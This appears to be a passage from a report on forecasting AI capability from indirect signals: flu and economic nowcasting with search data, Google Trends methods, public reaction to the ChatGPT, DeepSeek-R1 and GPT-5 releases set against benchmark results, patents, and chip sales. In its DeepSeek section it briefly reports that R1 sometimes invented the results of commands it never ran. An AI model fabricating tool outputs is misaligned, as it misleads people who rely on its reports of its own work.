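Yang and colleagues ran ARGO for each week from March 2009 to July 2015, using no CDC figures from that week or later. The table gives each method's mean absolute error divided by that of a persistence baseline, which repeats the CDC's figure for the week before. A value below 1 means the method had a smaller error than the baseline. The last column shows results for an autoregression that uses three past weeks of CDC data and no search data.

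| Period | ARGO | Google Flu Trends | Three past weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole period | 0.65 | 1.83 | 0.93 |
| Swine flu, 2009 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 2010–11 | 0.57 | 1.26 | 0.79 |
| 2011–12 | 0.75 | 3.28 | 0.95 |
| 2012–13 | 0.65 | 5.03 | 0.99 |
| 2013–14 | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| 2014–15 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.93 |

Over the whole period, the average error was 0.20 percentage points for the baseline, 0.13 for ARGO and 0.37 for Google Flu Trends. Google's 2009 result may overstate its model's accuracy, because Google had fitted the revised model to some of those weeks. ARGO also kept its advantage in a test that used the CDC's figures as they stood at the time, before later revisions.

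ARGO still made errors when flu activity changed suddenly. It underestimated the first jump in swine flu, in the week ending 2 May 2009, because the past figures held the estimate down. The next time it was refitted, it gave less weight to those figures and more to searches. The surge in searches in the winter of 2012–13 also distorted ARGO's estimates, but ARGO missed the peak by one week, while Google's model missed it by about four. Yang and colleagues warn that an abrupt change to the search engine would also make ARGO less accurate until it had refitted.

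The table doesn't show how much of the gain came from searches, because ARGO also uses a full year of past figures, while the model it is compared with uses three weeks. A cleaner test adds only Google's estimate to the three-week model. In the results of Yang and colleagues, this cut the error by only 4% over the whole period. It cut the error by 27% during swine flu but raised it by 3% in 2012–13. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, which also refits its model constantly, reports larger gains from adding Google's estimates, between 16.0% and 52.7% depending on the length of the training period. The benefit evidently varies a lot, and in the tests by Yang and colleagues it was large when flu followed an unusual pattern but absent when public alarm was greatest.

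### A rule that uses one number

Katsikopoulos and colleagues use a rule they call the recency heuristic, which repeats the latest CDC figure as its prediction. The rule has no parameters to fit, so it cannot overfit. Its mean absolute error was 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.38 for Google Flu Trends.

*Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) had already objected that earlier comparisons of this kind assumed forecasters had the CDC's revised figures. Forecasters have only provisional figures at the time, because some doctors report late and the CDC revises each week's figure for weeks afterwards. Katsikopoulos and colleagues therefore repeated their test with the first published figures, for the weeks that had them. The errors rose to 0.27 for the rule and 0.42 for Google, so the rule was still more accurate, but by a smaller margin.

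Kandula and Shaman also showed that Google's estimates were useful once corrected. They trained a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees, to predict the official figure from recent official figures and Google's current and recent estimates. Excluding the winter of 2012–13, the correction reduced Google's mean squared error by 44%. In that winter, it reduced the error from 5.75 to 0.62. Adding the corrected estimates to a standard forecasting model reduced its mean squared error by about a fifth for forecasts one to four weeks ahead.

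The International Journal of Forecasting published several replies to Katsikopoulos and colleagues, each titled *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*. Castle (2021) argued that the rule did well because it adapts, not because it is simple. If the average level of flu suddenly shifts, a model built around the old average keeps missing until somebody refits it, while the rule misses once and then starts from the new level. But the rule lags behind steady growth. If cases rise by 20% a week, its forecast, which is last week's figure, is too low by a sixth every time. A baseline for a growing quantity such as AI capability therefore has to continue the recent trend.

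Moss accepted the rule as a baseline but thought one week's notice was too short for public health decisions. Ben Taieb and Taylor objected that the test covered a single time series, gave no range of uncertainty and left out other time-series and machine-learning methods. The complaint about a single series is a little harsh, because the rule had also beaten Google in most weeks in all ten US regions.

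In their *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (2022), Katsikopoulos and colleagues tried adding some or all of the latest week's change to the forecast. This reduced the average error only slightly, so ignoring the trend had little effect on accuracy, at least for flu.

Castle's diagnosis seems right. The recency rule beat a search model that went years without correction. ARGO also used searches but was refitted weekly, and it beat the same kind of rule by about a third.

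### Car sales and unemployment claims

Search data have also modestly improved estimates in economics. Choi and Varian (2011), in *Predicting the Present with Google Trends*, estimated monthly sales at American car and parts dealers, which the Census Bureau publishes about two weeks after the month ends. Their baseline model used sales from one month and twelve months earlier, and they then added searches from the first week of the month in two Google categories, "Trucks & SUVs" and "Automotive Insurance".

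Choi and Varian refitted the model as each month's data arrived and forecast the next figure. Adding the search data cut the mean absolute error from 6.34% to 5.66%, or by about 11%. For the recession of December 2007 to June 2009, it cut the error from 8.86% to 6.96%, or by 21%. Someone who searches for trucks may well be about to buy one, so these searches are more closely linked to the outcome than searches for "Ebola" were. But the gain may be a little overstated, because Choi and Varian picked the two search categories after seeing which ones improved the fit over the whole period.

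Adding search data to a model of new claims for unemployment benefit raised the error from 3.37% to 3.68% overall but lowered it from 3.98% to 3.44% in the recession. The error also fell by between 1% and 22% around all four turning points the researchers examined. They identified those turning points afterwards, so a forecaster at the time wouldn't have known when to start trusting the searches. Still, the result fits the swine flu finding that search data add most when the recent past is a poor guide.

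### The official series behind the successes

All of these successes depended on a regularly updated official series that researchers trusted. Researchers used the CDC's weekly figures to correct ARGO and the Census Bureau's monthly figures to correct the car sales model. Neither series was perfect, but each came out soon enough for researchers to catch a bad estimate before errors built up for years.

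For AI capability, the closest substitute is repeated testing of new models under consistent conditions, which Epoch AI summarises in the ECI and METR in its time horizon. These results measure what systems do in tests, so a burst of publicity doesn't raise them directly. However, they arrive irregularly, only when somebody tests a newly available model, and they can miss systems that companies keep private. Benchmarks also saturate, so evaluators have to keep replacing some of their tests.

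A forecaster can still copy ARGO's method by starting from the trend in test results, adding a signal such as searches or revenue, and refitting after each new result. But ARGO had 104 weekly figures for each fit, and comparable tests of frontier models are much scarcer. With so few results to fit, a forecaster should add only one or two signals and drop any that don't help predict new results better than the trend alone.

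## Search interest and news coverage at three AI releases

Attention and AI capability moved differently at three releases, so a forecaster can use them to find out how far search and news volume respond to attention alone. ChatGPT set off a huge rise in attention in November 2022, with little change in what models could do. DeepSeek-R1 caused a stock-market rout in January 2025, a month after the quieter release of the model it was built on. GPT-5 disappointed much of the public in August 2025, although its test results were roughly on trend.

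### How Google Trends makes its numbers

Most claims about public interest in AI rest on Google Trends, a free tool that charts how often people search for something. The OECD's *Google Trends Data*, a methodological note, explains that Google takes a sample of searches, removes identifying details, and groups the searches by subject, place and time. For each period t, Google divides the searches for a term, q(t), by all searches in the same place and period, T(t). It then scales the result so that the highest value in the chart is 100:

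index(t) = 100 × [q(t)/T(t)] ÷ [the largest value of q/T in the chart]

The index therefore never shows how many people searched, and a new peak changes all the earlier values. Suppose searches for a term peaked in 2018 and then reached ten times that level in 2023. The 2018 peak drops from 100 to 10, and a month that stood at 4 drops to 0.4, which Google displays as "<1". A series on AI downloaded before ChatGPT's release and again afterwards would show different values for the same months. Each country's series is also scaled to its own peak of 100, so the OECD warns against comparing levels between countries.

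*How popular is ChatGPT?* (Stewart, 2023) made up for the missing units by charting AI alongside familiar subjects. For most of the previous decade, people worldwide had searched for AI about as often as for dinosaurs, but by February 2023 they were searching for it about as often as for birds.

Google Trends can track searches by term or by topic. A term covers searches that contain particular words, while a topic groups different spellings, languages and related phrases. Topics miss fewer relevant searches, but Google decides what belongs in them. With either option, ambiguous abbreviations bring in unrelated searches. The OECD had to remove Adobe Illustrator from its results for "AI" and neuro-linguistic programming from its results for "NLP", which in computing means natural language processing.

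Because Google works from samples, requests for the same series on different days can return slightly different numbers, especially for rare searches. Google's charts also carry notes about changes in how it collected the data at the start of 2011, 2016 and 2022, the last of them eleven months before ChatGPT's release. A jump at one of those dates may reflect the change in data collection rather than a change in public interest.

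Wikipedia page views are easier to reproduce. The Wikimedia Foundation publishes daily view counts for each article going back to July 2015, and separates out the bots it can identify. Because these are counts, a new peak doesn't change earlier values, and two researchers who download the same data should get the same figures. However, the counts can include disguised bots, and they miss people who get their answer from a search page or a chatbot. Like searches, page views also measure curiosity rather than capability, even when the figures can be reproduced exactly.

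### ChatGPT, November 2022

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a "research preview", with little publicity. According to an account that Willison (2023) quotes, some OpenAI employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT had a million users within five days. Stewart found that by late February, American searches for OpenAI had risen about fifteenfold, and Americans had searched for ChatGPT more than for Taylor Swift since its launch.

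News coverage rose too. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites in the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, which is a factor of 6.4, although the abstract calls it tenfold. They found the articles through Google Search, which may favour recent pages and so exaggerate the increase. For example, only about 1% of the Fox News articles in the sample date from before the launch, which could partly reflect how Google retrieves old articles. But Forbes, which had covered AI more than any other site before the launch, published over six times as many AI articles afterwards, so most of the rise is probably real.

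The people who built ChatGPT didn't think its capabilities explained the reaction. Heaven (2023) interviewed four of them for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, an oral history in MIT Technology Review. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, pointed out that the same basic models had been available to software developers for almost a year. John Schulman, a cofounder, said that on standard benchmarks the models' raw capabilities "don't actually differ substantially". OpenAI had tuned a model from its existing GPT-3.5 family for dialogue, using much the same method as for InstructGPT, an earlier model that followed written instructions.

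They had no obvious reason to play down their own product, and outside tests broadly support their account. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, tested six OpenAI models on 21 datasets of language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review or answering questions about a passage. The version of ChatGPT's model that OpenAI sold to developers, gpt-3.5-turbo, did about as well as text-davinci-003 on most tasks and somewhat worse on three of the nine kinds of task.

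Ye and colleagues also found gpt-3.5-turbo comparable on most tasks to text-davinci-002, from earlier in 2022. The comparison with text-davinci-003 would prove little by itself, because that model came out only days before ChatGPT. On laptop reviews, with no worked examples in the prompt, text-davinci-002 judged sentiment correctly 86.4% of the time, text-davinci-003 83.8% and gpt-3.5-turbo 85.6%.

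These datasets can't measure everything that improved. Schulman said that ChatGPT more readily inferred what the user wanted, and Liam Fedus, who also helped build it, said that adding conversational data had "a big positive impact". A tester who wrote careful prompts could get the older models to do most of the same work, so capability as this report defines it changed little. An ordinary person who typed a vague question saw a much larger difference. The surge in attention is therefore a poor signal of capability, though it is a fairly good signal of coming use.

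A fifteenfold rise in searches is a rise of 2.7 in the natural logarithm. A forecaster who took that rise as a signal of capability would have divided it by the invented slope of 1.1 from the first section and reported about 2.5 units of new capability, when the benchmarks showed almost none.

The six months of news after the launch include the March 2023 release of GPT-4, which was a large advance, and some of the extra articles must have been about it. Stewart's search figures avoid this problem because they stop in February. But GPT-4 also shows how late attention can be. OpenAI had finished training it in August 2022, when most Americans had hardly ever searched for the company's name, so the frontier had moved three months before the surge in searches began.

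### DeepSeek-R1, January 2025

The Chinese company DeepSeek released a language model called V3 in December 2024. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a version that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* notes that the two models have identical architectures. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and is rewarded for good answers.

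Specialists noticed V3 immediately. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* describes "universal and loud praise" for it, along with some doubt about how much was new, and calls it extremely good for the amount of computation it used. The wider public reacted a month later. DeepSeek released a phone app on 11 January, according to *DeepSeek Panic at the App Store*, and by Monday 27 January the app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's store.

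That day investors sold technology shares around the world. Carew, Cooper and Banerjee reported for Reuters that Nvidia's shares fell just under 17%, wiping out $592.7 billion in value, the largest one-day loss for any company on Wall Street. The Nasdaq index fell 3.1%. Much of the alarm concerned DeepSeek's statement, reported by Fortune (2025), that it had spent only $5.6 million developing its model.

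A forecaster tracking several attention signals would have had trouble interpreting them that evening. Downloads and headlines surged while the share price of the leading AI chip company fell sharply, all in response to the same news. Averaging the signals would have cancelled some of the movement, but the result would have been no better as a measure of what R1 could do.

METR, which measures time horizons, tested both models over the following weeks. In *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), it found that V3's ability to work on its own was about level with that of Anthropic's original Claude 3.5 Sonnet and below that of OpenAI's o1. In *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025), it compared R1 with V3 on 76 tasks, mostly in software, cybersecurity and AI research. R1's time horizon was slightly over 35 minutes, and V3's was slightly under 33. R1 performed slightly better than o1-preview,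 which OpenAI had released four months earlier, and much worse than the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

On a separate set of machine-learning research problems, R1 did only slightly better than V3, and it needed 16 hours to roughly match what o1 achieved in one hour.

R1 did better on other tests. Epoch AI rates it on par with o1 on benchmarks, and METR acknowledges that R1 beat V3 by 30 percentage points on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The gain was 7 points on SWE-bench Verified, which uses real bugs from software projects. The additional training evidently helped much more with self-contained problems than with long practical tasks.

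METR also made only a moderate effort to get the best performance out of R1, which sometimes invented the results of commands it had never run. METR thought further training for such work could improve the model considerably. The 35-minute estimate is therefore probably low. Even so, R1 was not clearly ahead of existing American models on any of these tests.

R1 stood out more on price. METR found that it cost 5 to 28 times less than comparable models, depending on the host. Whether this was a surprise depends on how fast costs were already falling.

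Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that training costs were falling fast enough to explain DeepSeek's result. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was dropping about fourfold a year. DeepSeek's V3 was also somewhat worse than the leading American models of a year earlier, which he counted as a further factor of two. V3 could therefore cost an eighth as much as those models and still be on trend. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. DeepSeek's figure for V3 was $5.6 million, so V3 beat the trend only if Sonnet cost more than about $45 million.

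Amodei was a competitor and used the essay to argue for tighter controls on chip exports to China. The conclusion also depends heavily on the guess of fourfold a year. In 2020, Amodei's own team had estimated 1.68-fold a year, though that estimate left out hardware and some other gains. At that rate, the expected saving is only about 3.4-fold, and DeepSeek would have been ahead of the trend if Sonnet cost more than about $19 million.

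Prices give some independent support to the faster rate. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the price per token for equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, or at least 3.3-fold a year. Prices include profit margins and the cost of running a model, so they can fall faster than training costs. DeepSeek's costs were probably not far from trend, though nobody outside the companies could be sure.

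R1 caused a shock that V3 had not, though Amodei thought V3 was the real innovation. He suspected that R1 drew attention partly because of an interface design choice that let users watch it reason, whereas o1 showed only its final answer. He also told ChinaTalk that many of those reacting had missed the earlier steps and were paying attention only because the company was Chinese.

Others thought the reaction was at least partly deserved. *Nvidia Wipes out Nearly $600 Billion in Market Value* (Li, 2025) quotes the investment bank Jefferies, which saw DeepSeek puncturing "some of the capex euphoria" that had followed huge spending commitments the week before. On this view, companies may buy fewer chips if good models need less computing power. Amodei called Nvidia's fall "baffling", because AI companies had always spent such savings on training better models.

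Researchers were impressed for a different reason. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), one said that almost all work that year on reinforcement learning for language models might have drawn on R1 in some way. A commenter in *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a LessWrong forum discussion, was struck most by R1-Zero, a sister model that learned to reason without first studying worked examples. The commenter asked whether it had already been obvious to the big AI companies or Amodei was deliberately playing it down, and cited the team behind the ARC-AGI benchmark, who thought R1-Zero mattered significantly more than R1.

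Both of these arguments can be right without R1 being at the frontier. The investors were worried about how much a given level of AI would cost, and the researchers were excited that a method OpenAI had kept secret was now public. Either of these, or a new national rivalry, can cause a burst of attention, and search volume doesn't distinguish between them. METR later found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were at about the level of frontier models from late 2024, so the company was still some way behind.

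### GPT-5, August 2025

The public's reaction to GPT-5, by contrast, was too negative. OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025, more than two years after GPT-4, and many people expected an equally large leap. That day OpenAI also removed several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, to which some users had become attached. The system that chooses which version of GPT-5 answers a question failed for part of the launch, so people got worse answers than the model could give. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days, but by then commentators were asking whether AI progress had stalled.

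METR's *Evaluation reports* dates its assessment of GPT-5 to launch day. METR estimated a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly one hour to four and a half. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released five and a half months earlier, had a time horizon of around 50 minutes. Since 2019 the frontier had been doubling about every seven months, and a forecaster who simply continued that pace from Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have expected

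50 × 2^(5.5/7) ≈ 86 minutes

by August. The pace may have quickened in 2024, and doubling every four months would give about 130 minutes. GPT-5's estimate of 137 minutes was therefore well above the slower trend and close to the faster one.

The measurement has wide error margins. OpenAI's o3, released in April, had scored about an hour and a half, which is within GPT-5's interval, so METR's result alone could not rule out a pause of a few months. But it did not support the idea that progress had stopped.

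Much of the disappointment with GPT-5 probably came from which earlier model people compared it with. Its time horizon was more than 25 times as long as GPT-4's, which METR measured at about five minutes, but only about one and a half times as long as o3's. Most of the gain over GPT-4 had already reached the public through o1, o3 and other models with less memorable names. An improvement released in one step will attract much more attention than the same total improvement released in six.

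Counting searches or articles would not have revealed the disappointment either, because people look up disappointing products as readily as impressive ones. A forecaster who read the articles would have learned of the disappointment, but might then have mistakenly lowered their estimate of AI progress.

### Do patents lead searches, or searches patents?

Three launches are a small sample, and all of them stand out because the public reacted strongly. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Coupled-NeuralHP*, looked for a regular link between AI innovation and public interest from January 2014 to December 2023. They measured innovation by the number of AI patent documents that the US Patent and Trademark Office published each month in eight fields, such as speech, vision and hardware. A machine-learning classifier had identified which documents were about AI.

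The search index measures public interest using American search data on 20 terms, including "machine learning", "self-driving car", "deepfake" and "ChatGPT". It puts the terms on a common scale and combines them using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that captures as much of their combined variation as possible. The index captured 58.8% of that variation.

The model has two linked parts. Patents follow a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. In simplified form,

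patent rate = softplus(baseline + lingering effect of past patents + γ · z)

where z is the underlying level of public interest and softplus is a function that keeps the rate positive. Public interest follows

z(this month) = A · z(last month) + B · x(last month) + a small correction + error

where x stands for the patent counts. The coefficient B carries influence from patents to searches, and γ carries it from searches to patents. Rafe and Das fitted versions of the model to 2014–2021, used 2022 to choose between them, refitted the winner on everything up to the end of 2022, and forecast 2023.

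The selected version had links from patents to searches but none in the other direction. The table gives the root mean squared error, which weights large errors heavily, for forecasts of 2023 patent counts made with and without search data.

| Model | Without search data | With search data |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Hawkes process | 532 | 673 |
| Rafe and Das's full model | 471 | 488 |

Adding searches made the simple model's error 27% larger, which is −0.27 on the score from the first section. In the full model, the error grew by less than 4%, but the increase was consistent, with a difference of 17 and a 95% interval of 12 to 22. One likely reason is that the models had learned from years of moderate interest in AI, and in 2023 searches went far outside that range while patent office activity changed little.

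The evidence that patents drive searches is much weaker. Deleting those links from the full model did not change its error on searches (0.295) or patents (471). Rafe and Das report that the one-way pattern held across five random starting points and four time windows, but they had switched off the reverse links, from searches to patents, in the chosen version, so no run of it could have found any. They had also capped the forward links, from patents to searches, at four of the eight possible, and the model used all four every time. When they tested their method on artificial data with known links, it recovered the forward ones fairly well (0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect) but the reverse ones poorly (0.40), so it could easily miss a real effect of public interest on patenting.

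Rafe and Das also tested whether the relationship between patents and searches broke at four events of 2022: the releases of DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion and ChatGPT, and the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. For every month of that year, they compared one model fitted to the surrounding two years with separate models for the months before and after. If the separate models fit much better, that would indicate a break. The improvement was largest for February, when none of the four events took place, and the month of ChatGPT's release ranked eleventh out of twelve. Because each separate model was fitted to only twelve months of data, the test would have missed all but a very sharp break.

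The larger problem for AI forecasters is that patents are a weak proxy for frontier capability. The US patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after its first filing, and grants usually come later, so many of the patent documents from 2023 describe work done in 2021 or earlier. A patent count gives a voice-controlled appliance the same weight as a new way of training language models. The count also depends on what the classifier includes as AI and on how many patents a company's lawyers think are worth having. AI companies can keep their most valuable training methods secret, but they would have to publish them to get a patent. No plausible patent count in November 2022 would have revealed that GPT-4 already existed.

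The study therefore gives forecasters one fairly solid result, which is that searches did not help predict patent counts in 2023. Nobody has shown with comparable data that searches predict test results.

### What search data measure well

Search data are much better at measuring awareness. American searches for OpenAI rose from below the level of Blockbuster Video, a defunct chain of rental shops, to about the level of Samsung, and by then far more Americans had clearly heard of the company. This information helps firms plan advertising campaigns and helps researchers judge when survey respondents will start to recognise a product's name. Surveys are a better check where they exist. Rafe and Das found a correlation of 0.57 between their index and the share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center that they had heard a lot about AI, but they had only three surveys. With three points,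 a correlation must exceed 0.99 for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

Search and news data can also track political salience, or how prominent an issue is in public debate. For this purpose, the content of news coverage adds a good deal of information beyond its volume. Ryazanov and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's launch, sentences about AI mentioned leaders and quoted statements more often, and the share of articles with language about danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Two people then read 400 danger-related sentences, half from before the launch and half from after. One judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, while the other judged that it was in 31% and 67.5%. A government that wanted to know whether voters would soon demand rules for AI could have learned something from those figures, regardless of benchmark results.

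Interest in one subject doesn't automatically spread to related ones. Stewart found that searches about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, had roughly quadrupled in two years, but saw no clear effect from ChatGPT. Alignment searches were by then about as common as searches for the colonization of the moon. Anyone tracking concern about a particular risk has to measure searches for that risk by name.

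Capability forecasters can still use search data as an estimate of attention, the A in the first section's equation. If a company's revenue jumps in the same month as searches for its product, some of the new customers probably came because of publicity, and a forecasting model that includes searches can adjust for that. Wikipedia page views may work better, because their past values stay fixed when the model is refitted.

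## Chip purchases and training compute

A company needs chips before it can train a model on them, so chip purchases may predict capability gains a year or more before anyone can test for them. Unlike web searches for "ChatGPT", chips also help cause those gains. But there are several steps between buying chips and having a better model, and each one makes purchases a weaker indicator.

| Step | Rough time | Why the signal weakens |
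|---|---|---|
| Order to delivery | Half a year for tens of thousands of chips, longer if the buyer needs a new data center | Plans slip and suppliers run short |
| Recorded sale to operation | One to two quarters | Sellers may record revenue before the chips reach a data center |
| Division among training, experiments and inference | No fixed time | Most computing power goes to other work |
| Training run | Up to about a year | Better algorithms can substitute for chips |
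| Finished model to release | Months (seven for GPT-4) | Companies can hold a model back |

### From order to release

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives the times for the first step. A developer that needs less than about $30 million of computing power can rent it almost at once. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a data center takes one to two years, and building a very large one takes two to three. At around $300 billion, the industry would need new chip factories, which take four to five years. Exceptions include Colossus, a data center with over 100,000 H100s that Elon Musk's company xAI built in 122 days. As a rule of thumb, Epoch AI adds a year of lead time for every tenfold increase in scale. Forecasters therefore get the most warning of the largest projects, although those plans also have the most time to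 change.

Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), investors then committed $34.5 billion for the chips. They are releasing the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, and expect to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027. A forecaster who counted the chips as installed at the announcement would have been more than a year and a half too early for some of them.

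Delivered chips also take time to install. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that this took about three months, and by the end of that year that it took weeks. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) allows one to two quarters between sale and operation, because Nvidia may record a sale to a server maker well before a data center receives the machine. Sales are growing so fast that this lag leaves a large gap between chips sold and chips running. Buyers had purchased about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but only about 16 million were running if the lag was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two.

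Training the final model takes a small part of a developer's computing power. The rest goes to experiments and, increasingly, to serving customers. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes in one calculation that final training takes a tenth, following an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI. Because this share is small, a company has room to raise it. If its total computing power doubles and it moves the share for training from 10% to 25%, its training compute grows fivefold. Epoch AI expected developers to keep scaling training compute in this way for another year or two even if their chip purchases slowed.

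AI developers can also increase training compute by running the same chips for longer. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, the training compute of frontier models has grown 4.8-fold a year since 2020, and about a third of that growth came from longer training runs. Runs much longer than a year seem unlikely, so this source of growth will run out.

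The steps between a recorded chip purchase and a released model take very roughly a year to a year and a half in total. Forecasters get somewhat less notice than that because sales data come out late. When Epoch AI published its sales estimates in late October 2026, Nvidia's latest reported quarter had ended in July.

### Why more compute gives better models

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind fitted a formula for loss, now known as the Chinchilla formula after one of their models. With N for the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D for the number of tokens it trains on, the formula has the form

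loss = L₀ + a/Nᵖ + b/D^q

Training takes about 6ND FLOP, so a bigger compute budget allows more parameters, more text or both, which shrinks the last two terms. They shrink slowly because p and q are only about 0.3, and no amount of compute brings the loss below L₀. The formula doesn't cover practical skill, which researchers have to measure separately.

Whitfill and colleagues estimated how time horizon changes with training compute in two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the training method is nearly the same and only the amount of compute varies. Time horizon rose roughly as training compute to the power 0.454, so ten times the compute gives a time horizon about 2.8 times as long, if nothing else changes.

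Changes in training methods weaken the link between compute and capability, however, because better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Whitfill and colleagues use the exponent of 0.454 and the growth rates of time horizons and training compute to infer that algorithmic progress is worth about a 3.5-fold increase in compute each year. At that rate, two years from now, reaching the same capability would take about a twelfth of the compute it takes today.

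*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that training compute for notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. Multiplying this by the rate of algorithmic progress gives growth in "effective" compute of about 14-fold a year, with chips and training time contributing slightly more than half on a logarithmic scale. But the 95% interval for algorithmic progress runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold a year. Compute's share would be about two thirds at the low end of that range and less than a third at the high end, so nobody knows precisely how much of the progress a chip count can capture.

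### How Epoch AI counts the chips

Chip companies rarely say how many AI chips they sell. For Nvidia, the largest seller, Epoch AI starts from the revenue that the company reports each quarter for AI computing. It divides that revenue among chip models, using executives' comments to investors, and then divides each part by an estimated price:

chips sold = revenue × share of revenue from that chip ÷ average price

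Nvidia reported $38.9 billion of data center compute revenue for the year to January 2024. If 80% of it came from H100s, roughly their share across 2023 and 2024, and the average price was $30,700, Nvidia sold about a million H100s that year.

For Google's own chips, called TPUs, Epoch AI estimates what Google pays Broadcom, which supplies them, and divides that by a price per chip calculated from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. Finally, it converts all chips to H100-equivalents by comparing the maximum number of 8-bit operations each can perform per second. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so it counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of the 90% intervals span about a factor of two, and the estimates for Amazon's chips are the least certain.

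In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips, excluding China. Epoch AI had estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. A constant price error would distort every count without affecting the growth rate. Undercounting the newest generation, however, could make recent growth look slower than it was. Epoch AI's explanations include price estimates that were slightly too high and some sales of cheaper, weaker Blackwell chips, which would raise the number of chips without adding as much computing power.

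Measured growth also depends on the unit. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips also move data faster, which H100-equivalents don't measure.

On this measure, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, as Juniewicz and You (2026) report in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Growth may have slowed further, but Epoch AI doesn't find the slowdown statistically significant, and it may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had begun to ship its next generation, Rubin, but had not yet recorded any revenue from it. Meanwhile, the computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled in a single quarter of 2026,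 according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

People easily confuse this rate with the growth of the total stock, which Epoch AI's *AI chip production* puts at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The stock includes all chips sold so far, and its average growth since 2022 still reflects the surge of 2023. If quarterly sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the stock will slow towards 2.5-fold even without a further slowdown in sales growth.

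### Attention that turned into chips

Nvidia's sales rose sharply after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Its revenue from AI computing was $11.3 billion in the year to January 2023, $38.9 billion the next year and $102.3 billion the year after that.

Epoch AI links the 2023 surge to the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and to Nvidia's new H100. The H100 would have arrived anyway, since Nvidia was shipping it by October 2022. Epoch AI says Nvidia's AI sales rose more than fourfold in 2023, while the computing power sold rose about sixfold. Higher spending therefore accounts for a factor of at least four, and more computing power per dollar accounts for a factor of up to about 1.5.

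Public attention probably caused a good part of the surge in spending, though some of it was a response to GPT-4, a real advance. Developers could use much the same models as ChatGPT's through most of 2022, so buyers could have learned what the technology did, but few placed large orders until the public noticed it. Nvidia's revenue from AI computing that year was less than a third of what it became in 2023. The sales figures may understate demand, because H100s were reportedly too scarce in 2023 for suppliers to meet all orders.

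Whatever prompted the orders, the chips added capacity for training models. xAI opened Colossus, one of the largest new sites, in August 2024 and used it to train Grok 3. It released the model in February 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT came out. A forecaster who dismissed the excitement of early 2023 as noise would have judged capability at the time correctly but missed the later gains.

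It is harder to show that the surge sped up progress. AI capability may have started improving faster in 2024, about when the new chips would have begun to have an effect. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, date the faster improvement on the ECI to late 2024, when companies began to release models that reason at length before answering. Because the new chips and the new method arrived together, a single surge is not enough evidence to separate their effects.

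Public attention doesn't always affect chip purchases. In the nine months after the stock-market sell-off over DeepSeek's R1, Nvidia's AI computing revenue was $111.0 billion, more than in all of the previous year.

### Whose chips they are

Global sales would track the frontier closely if frontier developers bought most of the chips, but they don't. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the five with the most computing power probably had less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. The estimates are tentative, and the evidence behind them varies a lot:

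| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million | Its disclosed data center capacity of 1.9 gigawatts |
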